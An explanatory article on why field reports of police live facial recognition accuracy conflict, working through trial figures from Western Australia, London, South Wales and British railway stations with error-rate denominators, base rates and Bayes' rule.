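# Why field reports on the reliability of deployed AI systems contradict each other, and how to reconcile them

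## What does it mean to call a deployed AI system reliable?

The reliability of an AI system is how often it gives the right answer in the conditions where people use it. Developers, public bodies and their critics usually state it as an error rate, which is the number of mistakes divided by the number of occasions on which the system could have made one. They often disagree about which occasions to count and what counts as a mistake, so two reports on the same system can give error rates that differ by a factor of thousands, even if both calculate correctly. Police trials of live facial recognition are an unusually clear example. This software compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist, the set of face images of wanted people used in that deployment, and alerts officers to possible matches.

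Australia's first trial of live facial recognition ran in Western Australia from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Police parked a marked van at 43 public locations, 100 times in all. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a page on the state government's website, reports that the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and the software raised 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. Officers made 122 arrests. The force put the error rate at 0.00065% and took this to reflect "a high level of system accuracy".

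The percentage is correct. Nine divided by 1,380,882 is 0.00065%, or about one face in 153,000. It is also correct that nine divided by 292 is 3.1%, or about one alert in 32. The rate per alert is about 4,700 times the rate per face, entirely because the denominators differ.

A shopper the police aren't looking for needs the rate per face to know how likely the van is to flag her by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert and is deciding whether to stop a man needs the rate per alert. Neither rate is enough on its own to judge the system. For example, software that scanned the same 1.38 million faces and never raised an alert would have found nobody, but its error rate would have been 0% by the force's calculation.

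On 23 June, before the trial had produced any results, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) made the opposite calculation. It imagined a system with 99.9% accuracy scanning 100,000 innocent people and one real suspect. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would give 100 false alarms, so about 99% of police interventions would fall on the wrong person. The arithmetic is correct under those assumptions, but the assumed false alarm rate turned out to be far too high for this trial. At 0.1%, the van would have raised roughly 1,380 false alerts over the five months, and police reported nine. There were also many more wanted people than one per 100,000 passers-by.

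The interim results of the WA facial recognition trial listed more than 900,000 faces, 209 alerts and 79 arrests. Adam Andreotta, an AI ethicist at Curtin University in Perth, doubted that a count of successes was the right measure. RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026) reports his view that the test of success is how well innocent people are protected when the system gets things wrong. No error rate can settle that, because it depends on what officers do to the people they stop by mistake. But judging the burden on innocent people still requires knowing how many of them the system flags, and out of how many.

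### How live facial recognition works

While Police Commissioner Col Blanch was briefing reporters on the trial's first week, the facial recognition van flagged a woman in the crowd. Officers approached her. She had failed to appear in court, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

To produce that alert, the software had to detect her face in the live video, within a defined stretch of pavement that police call the zone of recognition. It converted the face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and compared the template with those of the police photographs on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is higher when the two faces are more alike. Before the deployment, police had set a threshold, and the system raises an alert when a score exceeds it. Her face scored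 above the threshold against one photograph. For nearly everyone else at the scene, no comparison scored high enough, so the system blurred their faces on the operator's screen and deleted their templates immediately.

Under the rules in Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026), a trained operator and an engagement officer (the one who would approach the person) must both review an alert before anyone acts on it. They consider how similar the two images look, the score, and circumstances such as lighting. If they are satisfied, an officer may speak to the person and confirm who they are. The alert alone does not give police grounds for an arrest.

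"The system" can mean the software alone or the software together with the people who check its output, and the two can have quite different error rates. When the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tests facial recognition for British police, it measures the software without the operator's judgement. When a police force counts its own results in the street, officers have usually already looked at them.

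Settings matter as well as software. Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) named NeoFace M40, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, as the intended choice, and Biometric Update spotted an NEC logo in the force's video about the trial. The force describes its threshold as conservative, meaning that it is set high to reduce false alerts, though the system then misses more of the people police are looking for. Biometric Update put the watchlist at around 4,000 people, whereas the news agency AAP gave 8,000. Both could be right, since police aimed to compile a fresh list within the 24 hours before each deployment, but a reader would need to know the list's size to compare this trial with another.

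### The two-by-two table

Everyone who walks past the camera either is on the watchlist or is not, and the system either raises an alert for them or does not. That gives four possible outcomes, which fit in a table with two rows and two columns. With the Western Australian figures in place, it looks like this:

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | *a* = 283 (correct alerts) | *b* = 9 (false alerts) | 292 |
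| No alert | *c* = unknown (missed people) | *d* = unknown (correctly ignored) | 1,380,590 |
| Total | unknown | unknown | 1,380,882 |

The table gives four measures, and nearly every published figure on a system of this kind is one of them or a muddled version of one.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of watchlist people passing the camera whom the system correctly flags | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | cannot be computed |
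| False positive rate | Share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | about 0.00065% |
| Precision | Share of alerts that are correct | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 96.9% |
| Base rate | Share of all passers-by who are on the watchlist | (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) | at least 0.02% |

The terms vary between fields. Doctors call precision the positive predictive value and the base rate the prevalence, and they often quote specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Biometrics specialists call sensitivity the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive rate the false positive identification rate (FPIR). The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) defines both rates for a given threshold and number of images on the watchlist, so a TPIR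 or FPIR quoted without those two settings is incomplete.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate each use one column of the table. Precision uses the top row, which spans both columns, so it depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. A force therefore cannot work out its precision from a laboratory's figures without knowing the base rate.

The force's 0.00065% is very nearly the false positive rate. An exact calculation would leave people on the watchlist out of the divisor, but they were so small a part of the crowd that this would not visibly change the result. The 3.1% is one minus the precision. The police figure is a meaningful measurement, but it was wrong to present it as the accuracy of the whole system.

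The figure of 283 comes from subtracting the 9 incorrect alerts from the total of 292, so it counts every alert as correct unless police called it incorrect. The outcomes the force lists are 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders identified, 10 people identified to check on their welfare and 9 incorrect alerts. These add up to 287, five short of the total, but the categories probably overlap. In the first week, according to Biometric Update, 33 alerts led to 19 arrests, 2 welfare checks, 21 engagements with registered sex offenders and 2 incorrect alerts. Those add up to 44, so some people must appear under two headings. If the same happened throughout the trial, more than five alerts have no listed outcome. Both *a* and *b* also depend on how police decide that an alert was right.

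The total of 1,380,882 also counts faces rather than people, so it may include the same commuter on several days. The force cannot say how many different people it scanned because the system deletes the template of anyone it does not flag.

Small counts also make error rates uncertain. In the first week, 2 of 33 alerts were wrong, or 6.1%, about double the 3.1% for the whole trial. This difference isn't evidence that the system improved, because with only 33 alerts the standard 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 2% to 20%. Even for the whole trial, with 9 wrong alerts out of 292, the interval is about 1.6% to 5.8%.

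### The empty cell

Nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past the van without setting off an alert. The system kept nothing about people it did not flag, under a rule that protects the privacy of passers-by. Even if it had kept their images, someone would have had to identify each person to count the misses.

The system probably missed some people. The force's own equality assessment listed reasons to expect misses: photographs several years old, children under fourteen, facial surgery, head coverings, and changes in appearance. We can see how much the gap matters by holding everything the force published fixed and varying only the number of missed people.

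| Missed people (*c*) | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 90% | 0.00065% | 96.9% | 0.02% |
| 283 | 50% | 0.00065% | 96.9% | 0.04% |
| 2,547 | 10% | 0.00065% | 96.9% | 0.20% |

The bottom row may well be far-fetched, but the published totals don't rule it out. The press release would have been the same whether the van caught nine in ten of the wanted people who passed it or one in ten. Arrests are useful evidence that the system finds some wanted people, but they don't show what share it finds.

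Testers can count the misses by running a seeded test, in which they put known people on the watchlist and have them walk past the camera. For the footage used in the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation, 401 recruits (actors, extras and police cadets) joined the crowds at five police deployments in London in 2022 and were told to walk through the zone of recognition ten times each. The Western Australian results include no seeded test. The force reasonably cites British and American testing of the algorithm, but the sensitivity measured on London streets may not hold at a bus station in Perth.

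### Why medical testing is a useful model

Medicine has had this problem for decades. Blood tests and scans also sort people into positive and negative, make both kinds of mistake, and have published accuracy figures that disagree. A test can look excellent in a study of very ill hospital patients and healthy volunteers, then do much worse among people who visit a general practice with vague symptoms. Researchers in diagnostic accuracy, the field that studies how well medical tests work, had to learn to tell whether such conflicts came from the test, the patients or the study design. Their basic tool is the two-by-two table.

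Medical studies can also have this gap in their data. If only patients with a positive scan get a biopsy, researchers can count the false positives but not the cancers that the scan missed. The Western Australian trial has the same design, with officers checking the positives instead of a biopsy. The comparison is imperfect because patients agree to be tested and a hospital can follow them up a year later, whereas a crowd at a bus station disperses.

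These are the main causes that can make correctly computed figures disagree:

- Denominators: one report divides the mistakes by all faces and another divides them by alerts.
- Base rates: the fewer wanted people there are in a crowd, the larger the share of alerts that are false, even when the software is unchanged.
- Thresholds: a higher threshold means fewer false alerts and more misses, and a longer watchlist gives each passer-by more chances of a false match.
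- Populations: some people are harder to recognise than others, and a change in a test's sensitivity or false positive rate for that reason is a spectrum effect.
- Operating conditions: light, camera position, crowding, image quality and staff procedure differ from one deployment to the next.
- Reference standards: evaluators use different methods to decide what the right answer was in each case, and some have no method for the people who set off no alert.

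## How were the same police trials reported as both accurate and mostly wrong?

Britain had the same argument seven years before the dispute over Western Australia's 0.00065% figure. Between August 2016 and February 2019 the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, ran ten test deployments of live facial recognition. Two academics watched the last six and published a review in July 2019, from which journalists concluded that the system was wrong four times out of five. The force answered that the system made one mistake in 1,000 in the same deployments.

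These results come from an older generation of NEC's NeoFace, so they don't measure the performance of what police use now. By October 2025 the Metropolitan Police was quoting a false alert rate of 0.0003% over more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. But the reviewers published their counts in unusual detail, so readers can recalculate almost every percentage in the dispute and see where it came from.

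### Six deployments, 46 alerts

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, covered two deployments at Stratford in the summer of 2018, two in Soho that December and two in Romford in early 2019. They sat in the control room while officers monitored the camera feeds, spoke to the officers on the street, attended briefings and debriefings, and read the force's legal and planning documents. They examined accuracy, but focused mainly on whether the trials were lawful, and thought it highly possible that a court would rule that they were not.

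The software raised 46 alerts over the six days. Fussey and Murray set aside three because no officers were yet on the street to respond, and one because the system had matched the same person twice in an afternoon. That left 42. Officers in the control room compared the two images behind each alert and rejected 16 pairs as not credible. They sent colleagues after the other 26 people, four of whom got away, usually by disappearing into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22 and checked who they were. Eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

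Eight of the 42 alerts were confirmed correct, or 19%, which is where "wrong four times out of five" came from. Davies (2019) wrote in the ABC News article *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* that 81% of the people flagged were innocent. The counts don't quite support that, because identity checks showed only 14 of the 34 unconfirmed alerts to be wrong. Operators rejected another 16 alerts and four people got away, and nobody ever found out who those 20 people were. Fussey and Murray warned in a footnote against reading "verifiably correct on eight occasions" as "only correct on eight occasions".

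The share of wrong alerts was between 33% (14 of 42) and 81% (34 of 42), probably near the top of that range. If the operators were right about all 16 pairs they rejected, 30 alerts (71%) were wrong, even without counting any of the four people who got away. The headline was roughly right about the size of the problem, but it stated as fact something police had never checked.

The operators' own record is a reason for caution here. They accepted 26 pairs as matches, but 14 of the 22 later checked on the street were wrong. People who accept that many bad matches may also reject some good ones.

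### One error in 1,000 faces

Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner, replied that the force was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone" of the review, and that the deployments had succeeded in identifying wanted offenders. Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* explains that the force preferred to compare its matches with the total number of faces processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. Some of the coverage left out that denominator. The technology news site Verdict reported a mistake in one out of every 1,000 "cases", which a reader could easily take to mean alerts or stops.

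Face counts for two of the six days allow a rough check of the 0.1% figure. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, took them from an evaluation that the force published in 2020. At Stratford on 28 June 2018, the cameras processed about 10,000 faces in six hours and the software raised five alerts, none of which police confirmed as correct. At Romford in February 2019, they processed 10,100 faces in six and three-quarter hours and the software raised 13 alerts, three of which led to arrests. The ten unconfirmed alerts at Romford are about 0.1% of the faces processed. Fussey and Murray list 16 alerts for that day, which would raise the rate to about 0.13%.

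Even if all 34 unconfirmed alerts from the six deployments were false, the false-alert rate would be one in 1,000 or better as long as the cameras processed at least 34,000 faces. The two known days account for 20,100, so the other four, two of which were in Soho a week before Christmas, would need to add about 14,000. That seems likely enough. The totals are uncertain, though. Another figure in circulation, about 18,260 faces for all ten deployments, is lower than the sum for these two days alone. If 18,260 were the right total for the six, the rate would be about one in 540.

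| What someone counted | Counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that an identity check showed to be correct | 8 of 42 | 19.0% |
| Alerts that an identity check showed to be wrong | 14 of 42 | 33.3% |
| Alerts that operators rejected | 16 of 42 | 38.1% |
| Alerts that nobody showed to be correct | 34 of 42 | 81.0% |
| Stops in which officers had the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 63.6% |
| Unconfirmed alerts per face, Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 5 of 10,000 | 0.05% |
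| Unconfirmed alerts per face, Romford, February 2019 | 10 of 10,100 | 0.10% |
| The force's own claim, per face | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

Ball's figures therefore hold up. His complaint about balance is less convincing, because Fussey and Murray sent the force a draft and offered a right of reply, which it chose not to use. A low error rate per face doesn't rebut anything in the review either, because a good system can still produce the 81% figure if the people it is looking for are rare enough. In the two deployments with face counts, the cameras processed about 6,700 faces for every wanted person whom police confirmed. Marsh, a defender of the technology quoted in Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition*, assumed otherwise when he called the 81% figure absurd and said police ought to scrap the system if it were true.

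The campaign group Big Brother Watch made the opposite complaint, that the force could overstate its accuracy by using an error rate per face, which takes no account of how many true matches there were. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, just after the force had moved from trials to permanent use, the cameras saw 8,600 faces and the software raised seven false alerts and one genuine one. The force divides false alerts by faces seen, which gives an error rate of 0.08%. The campaigners divide them by total alerts, which gives 87.5%. Their criticism of how the force used its number is correct, but the rate per face is still the right one for a passer-by who wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged.

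### The passer-by, the person stopped and the commander

A woman who walked through Romford on the February day in question and was not on the watchlist had about a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alert. Her chance of being stopped was lower, because the operators rejected six alerts that day. Officers stopped at most seven people by mistake out of some 10,100. She could reasonably ignore a risk that small. But if she passed such a camera on 200 working days a year, and each pass carried the same independent risk, she would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alert. In practice, her risk would depend on how much she looked like someone on the list, so a few people would face most of the risk.

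The error rate was far higher among people whom officers had already stopped. Officers had the wrong person in 14 of those 22 stops, so they should have started each conversation expecting the match to be wrong. Fussey and Murray instead saw what they called a presumption to intervene, meaning that officers tended to act on a match once the computer had suggested it. That would have seemed reasonable to an officer who had heard only the "one error in 1,000" figure.

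For a commander deciding whether to repeat the exercise, the relevant result is that officers correctly identified eight people over six days and stopped 14 by mistake, or nearly two wrong stops for each right one. Even the eight need some qualification, because the force assembled its watchlists by hand from several databases that were updated at different speeds. Officers sometimes stopped people over a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for something more minor. In those cases the face match was correct, but the watchlist entry was out of date.

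Some planners at the force also considered the number of names on the watchlist as a denominator, and argued that longer lists would bring more alerts. Fussey and Murray found no such pattern. The first Stratford deployment, the shortest of the six, produced one alert for every 98 names, and the first Soho deployment produced one for every 445.

The commander most needed to know how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, but police couldn't count them among the real suspects. Their partial remedy amounted to a small seeded test inside the live operation, using a separate "blue" list of police officers, technical staff and others involved in the trial. When someone on this list walked past without an alert, the technical team could record a miss.

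### The force's own evaluation

The Metropolitan Police published its own evaluation in 2020, prepared with the National Physical Laboratory. It covered all ten deployments and gave each a technical objective that built on the last. Across the ten deployments, officers stopped people 27 times after an alert, found the right person ten times and made nine arrests. The evaluators concluded that live facial recognition was a valuable tool for the police.

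The force and its critics agreed almost exactly on the share of stops that found the right person. The force's figure was ten out of 27, or 37%, and Fussey and Murray's was eight out of 22, or 36%. Readers of the news coverage in 2019 could not have known that the two figures were so close.

The two sets of counts together also explain an older headline. In 2018 The Independent's *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm* repeated the newspaper's earlier finding that 98% of the London alerts were false. The four deployments before Fussey and Murray arrived had produced 104 alerts, 96 of them at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. If police confirmed ten correct matches across all ten deployments and eight came in the last six, only two came in the first four. That leaves 102 of 104 alerts unconfirmed, or 98%. A reader could therefore have seen figures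 of 98%, 81%, 64% and 0.1% for one force's trials, all derivable from published counts.

The evaluators credited much of the improvement to longer watchlists, which grew from around 250 people to more than 2,000 before most of the arrests. This is plausible, since a longer list gives the cameras more people to find. But the force also introduced a reportedly better algorithm during the early deployments and fitted apparently more capable cameras between the Soho and Romford deployments. Six of the eight correct matches occurred at Romford. With so few matches and so many changes at once, nobody can separate the effect of the list from that of the cameras.

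### South Wales and the football final

South Wales Police had faced the same dispute a year earlier. In June 2017 the force used live facial recognition around the Champions League final in Cardiff. A 2018 news article, *A facial recognition program used by British police*, reported 2,470 alerts, 2,297 of them false, which leaves 173 (7.0%) correct. Hudson (2018), in the trade press article *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match'*, put the share of correct alerts at 8% and reported the force's defence, which was based on arrests and convictions.

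The 450 arrests that the news article credits to the technology don't show that the live system was accurate, because South Wales Police used NEC's software in two ways. Staff ran it on live street cameras, and they also used it to compare still images from past crimes with roughly half a million custody photographs. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018), from Cardiff University, reports only 18 arrests from the live deployments between June 2017 and March 2018. Most of the rest presumably came from the searches of still images. The article also says that the cameras at the final checked people against 500,000 images, but the watchlist there held about 1,200.

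The Cardiff team, which had access to the alert data and the operators' logbooks, counted 2,632 alerts for the final, of which operators had marked 78, or 3%, as correct. The force counted 173 correct alerts. Subtracting the smaller events from the team's totals leaves 1,916 alerts that operators marked as false and 638 with no usable result. Those 638 could easily include the 95 correct alerts that make up the difference, but the logbooks were blank or unclear, so nobody can check. At least part of the difference may also come from which watchlists each side counted, since the Cardiff total included 367 matches to police staff on the force's own blue list.

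South Wales Police could not have answered its critics with a rate per face, as the Metropolitan Police later did, because it had no count of the faces scanned. It only began deploying an NEC tool that counted them in the autumn of 2017. The final would probably have looked bad by that measure as well. For 2,297 false alerts to amount to one in 1,000 faces, the cameras would have had to process about 2.3 million faces over the four days. At the pace of the Stratford deployment, that would take nearly 1,400 hours of filming. The force had several vans and fixed cameras in Cardiff, but they seem unlikely to have scanned that many faces.

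Its causes were fairly ordinary. The watchlist combined custody photographs with pictures from social media and surveillance footage, and people in them were squinting, smiling or turned to one side. Fifteen people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts, and 13 of them had pictures of this kind. The force had also set a low threshold on NEC's recommendation. The system lagged or froze in dense crowds, and once took 90 seconds to alert the operator after detecting a match. After the final, the force used only good custody photographs, repeatedly changed the settings and moved to a newer algorithm, and the results improved unevenly.

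| Event | Alerts | Marked correct by operators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, June 2017 | 2,632 | 78 | 3% |
| Elvis festival, Porthcawl | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Anthony Joshua boxing match, October 2017 | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Autumn rugby internationals (four events) | 91 | 13 | 14% |
| Kasabian concert | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Six Nations rugby (three events), early 2018 | 48 | 22 | 46% |

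The Elvis festival had the highest share of correct alerts even though it used the old algorithm. That result is weak evidence, because there were only 18 alerts and the 95% interval for the underlying share runs from about 39% to 80%. Davies and colleagues attributed the rise from 3% to 46% to the new algorithm and to operators becoming more familiar with the settings. Better photographs must also have contributed.

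The reports also define a true positive differently. In South Wales, an alert was a true positive if the operator in the van thought it was correct. Operators marked 22 of the 48 alerts at the Six Nations games (46%) as correct. Officers who stopped people after those 22 alerts made five arrests and found seven of the matches to be wrong, and most of the others had no clear outcome. The London reviewers counted only matches that police confirmed in person, and by that standard the 46% falls to about 10% (five of 48). By the Welsh definition, all 26 London alerts that operators accepted would have been true positives, and London's figure would have been 62% instead of 19%.

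South Wales Police responded better to the Cardiff evaluation of its trials than the Metropolitan Police did to the Essex one. Richard Lewis, speaking for the force in the BBC's *Police facial recognition 'needs considerable investment'*, said that the evaluation gave a "balanced perspective". Its tone may be part of the reason, since the Cardiff researchers had concluded that the technology could certainly help police identify suspects, given enough money and effort.

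### What the trials could not measure

The Cardiff team also ran a small trial with people whose images it had put on the system, and found that the software had the potential to recognise 76% or more of them. The researchers called this a very rudimentary indication. Unlike the figures in the table above, it estimates sensitivity, so it is compatible with most alerts in the street being false.

The police operations in London and South Wales, like the Western Australian trial, could not have produced such an estimate from their suspects. The officers also could not get a full count of false alerts, because they stopped only some of the people the software flagged. The blue lists could have filled part of the gap, but in South Wales their logging broke down so badly that the Cardiff team dropped the blue matches from its later results.

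The German federal police and the railway company Deutsche Bahn took the opposite approach when they tested software from three suppliers at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018. For the first phase, they recruited 312 volunteers, put their pictures on the watchlist and gave each of them a transmitter. The testers therefore knew when a volunteer had passed the cameras and could count misses as well as hits without stopping anyone. But no officers responded to the alerts, so the trial could not show how police would use them or reveal problems like those in London, where four of the 26 people officers went after got away and most of those they stopped were the wrong person.

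A test with volunteers can still be too small to be useful. At the Nice carnival in February 2019, the city tried several uses of facial recognition over three days, including checking people one by one against their own photographs. Eight volunteers took part in that check, one of them in disguise and another with a photograph 40 years old. The city called the trial a success, but even if the system had matched all eight correctly, its true success rate could have been around 70%.

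Fussey and Murray could not establish whether the Metropolitan Police had ever considered starting with volunteers, as Berlin did, before it began stopping people in the street. Whatever its design, a trial also needs a standard of success set beforehand. The Metropolitan Police had technical objectives for its deployments, but Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for establishing whether the system was useful to policing, though that was one of the force's stated aims. South Wales Police had hoped to learn about crime prevention, but the Cardiff researchers could not quantify any effect on it. Without an agreed standard, each side could choose its denominator after seeing the results.

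## How do base rates change the share of alerts that are correct?

Agreeing on a denominator would not have settled the London dispute, because the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. Two police forces can run the same software at the same threshold, both count their mistakes per alert, and still publish opposite results. In London in 2026, the Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, came close to demonstrating this by accident.

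### From sensitivity to precision

Suppose a million people walk past a camera and 1,000 of them are on the watchlist. A seeded test of the Metropolitan Police's system found a sensitivity of 89% and a false positive rate of 0.017%. At those rates, the software flags 890 of the 1,000 listed people and about 170 of the other 999,000. Officers therefore receive about 1,060 alerts, of which 84% are correct.

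Suppose the same software scans a million people, but only 100 of them are on the list. It flags 89 of those 100. Nearly a million people are still not on the list, so the software still raises about 170 false alerts, and precision falls to 34%. With ten listed people in the million, precision falls to 5%.

Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the general formula. Here the evidence is an alert, and the question is how likely the person is to be on the watchlist:

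precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all passers-by whom the system flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. The last column below repeats the calculation with a much lower false positive rate, close to the one the Metropolitan Police now reports from street use.

| Base rate | Correct alerts per million people | False alerts per million people | Precision | Precision with a false positive rate of 0.0003% |
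|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 890 | 170 | 84% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89 | 170 | 34% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 170 | 5% | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 170 | 0.5% | 23% |

Half the alerts are correct when the base rate roughly equals the false positive rate divided by the sensitivity. This threshold is about 1 in 5,200 for the tested system and about 1 in 300,000 at the lower false positive rate. In any crowd where listed people are rarer than the threshold, most alerts will be wrong.

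Doctors see the same effect at much higher base rates. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the person ill. One test, T-SPOT.TB, had a sensitivity of 88% and a false positive rate of 14%. About 4.7% of people in the United States had the infection, against 54.6% in the Ivory Coast. By Bayes' rule, a positive T-SPOT.TB result would be correct 24% of the time in the United States and 88% in the Ivory Coast. The paper assumed that the test performs equally well in both countries, which it acknowledged was somewhat artificial, but this isolates the effect of the base rate.

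### Two police forces, one false positive rate

The Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 counted 3,147,436 faces and 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. The force's press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), divided the ten false alerts by the number of faces to get a rate of 0.0003%. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives a precision of 99.5%, so in this case both denominators produce a favorable result.

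Newer figures are almost identical. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each camera deployment. The deployments from 6 January to 7 September total about 4.07 million faces and 2,400 alerts, and the force recorded 13 of the alerts as false.

The British Transport Police began a pilot on the concourses of large London stations on 11 February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces and had one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), which summarises a *Metro* story. That is a false positive rate of about 0.0003%, the same as the Metropolitan Police's. By late September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, and *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) still reported one false match and no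 arrests that came directly from the technology.

An earlier trial in Croydon, south London, is an even closer comparison. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* covers six months in which fixed cameras scanned over 470,000 passers-by, with one false alert and more than 170 arrests. The force has not released its full evaluation, as Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes, so outsiders can't check the false alert count.

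| Deployments | Faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,067 | 10 | 0.0003% | 99.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, 6 January to 7 September 2026 | about 4.07 million | about 2,400 | 13 | 0.0003% | 99.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | over 170 arrests | 1 | 0.0002% | about 99% or more |
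| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| British Transport Police, to September 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0002% | 0% |

The software and its settings don't explain the difference. The British Transport Police uses NEC's NeoFace M40, the same algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory tested for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. A British Transport Police spokesperson quoted in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) attributed the lack of matches partly to a "deliberately high threshold". But the force's *Frequently asked questions* puts that threshold at 0.64, which the Metropolitan Police also used in every deployment it listed for 2026.

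The Metropolitan Police's watchlists held around 17,000 to 18,700 people each time, while the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) gives a typical size of several hundred to a few thousand. During the pilot, the railway force also listed only people it wanted itself, and only in connection with serious offences or certain court orders. Jaffer reports that officers at these deployments arrested four people wanted by other forces, none of them because of an alert. Wanted people were passing through the stations, but the software could not identify those who were not on the watchlist.

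The Metropolitan Police has scanned faces outside some of the same stations, using its longer list. At King's Cross on 15 April, it had eight alerts from 26,343 faces, one of them false. On Duke Street Hill, beside London Bridge station, on 1 July, it had eight from 27,957, none of them recorded as false. At that rate, half a million faces would produce roughly 150 alerts. This is a rough estimate because the crowd on a pavement differs somewhat from the crowd on a concourse.

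If listed people had been as common in the stations as they seem to be in the Metropolitan Police's crowds, about 370 of them would have passed the cameras. It isn't believable that the same algorithm at the same threshold would have missed them all. It may well have missed some, though, since the railway force warns in its policy that more matches can be missed in busier areas. The policy also provides for regular tests with a blue list, like the one in the earlier London trials. The force should therefore have some measure of the system's sensitivity in stations, but the policy doesn't include that measure in its list of results to publish.

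### Estimating a base rate that nobody observed

Police forces seldom know the base rate in the field because, as in Western Australia, nobody counts the people on the watchlist whom the system misses. The number of correct alerts gives only a minimum for the base rate. The Metropolitan Police had 2,067 correct alerts from 3,147,436 faces, so at least one passer-by in about 1,500 was on its watchlist.

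Epidemiologists have a way to go further, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the share of people who test positive, which is easy to observe. Some positives are true and some are false, so:

alert rate = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

base rate = (alert rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

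Suppose a survey with the T-SPOT test found that 17.5% of Americans tested positive. Subtracting the 14% false positive rate leaves 3.5%, and dividing by 0.74 (the test's sensitivity of 0.88 minus 0.14) gives 4.7%, the prevalence that Bentley and colleagues used. Taking 17.5% as the prevalence would overstate it almost fourfold.

The same method can be applied to the Metropolitan Police's year, when the alert rate was 0.066%. With the sensitivity of 89% and false positive rate of 0.017% measured in testing, the base rate comes out at about 1 in 1,800. But that false positive rate would have produced about 535 false alerts among 3.1 million faces, and the force recorded ten. The 0.0003% rate from the street is a better input and gives about 1 in 1,400. If sensitivity is only 51%, as another test of the system found, the estimate is 1 in 780. The force's alert data are about as good as such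 data get, but the estimate still varies by nearly a factor of two depending on which sensitivity is used.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces to expect a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios, measured per person passing. With the Metropolitan Police's estimated base rate of 1 in 1,400 and a sensitivity of 89%, a system with a 0.1% false alert rate would be right in only about 40% of its alerts. At the same false alert rate, fewer than 1% of alerts in the railway pilot would have been correct. Capping the false alert rate limits how many passers-by are wrongly flagged, but it doesn't ensure that most alerts are correct.

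The correction breaks down when the alert rate is close to the expected false positive rate. One alert in 500,000 faces is a rate of 0.0002%. Subtracting a false positive rate of 0.0003% leaves a negative number, so the estimated share of railway passengers on the watchlist is less than zero. Analysts usually replace such a result with zero, but people on the list may still have passed. A better approach is to estimate how common correct alerts could be if none appeared in 500,000 faces. The upper end of a 95% interval for that rate is roughly three divided by the number of faces, or about 1 in 167,000. If sensitivity in the stations was 89%, at most about 1 in 150,000 passengers was on the list. If it was 10%, the limit rises to about 1 in 17,000.

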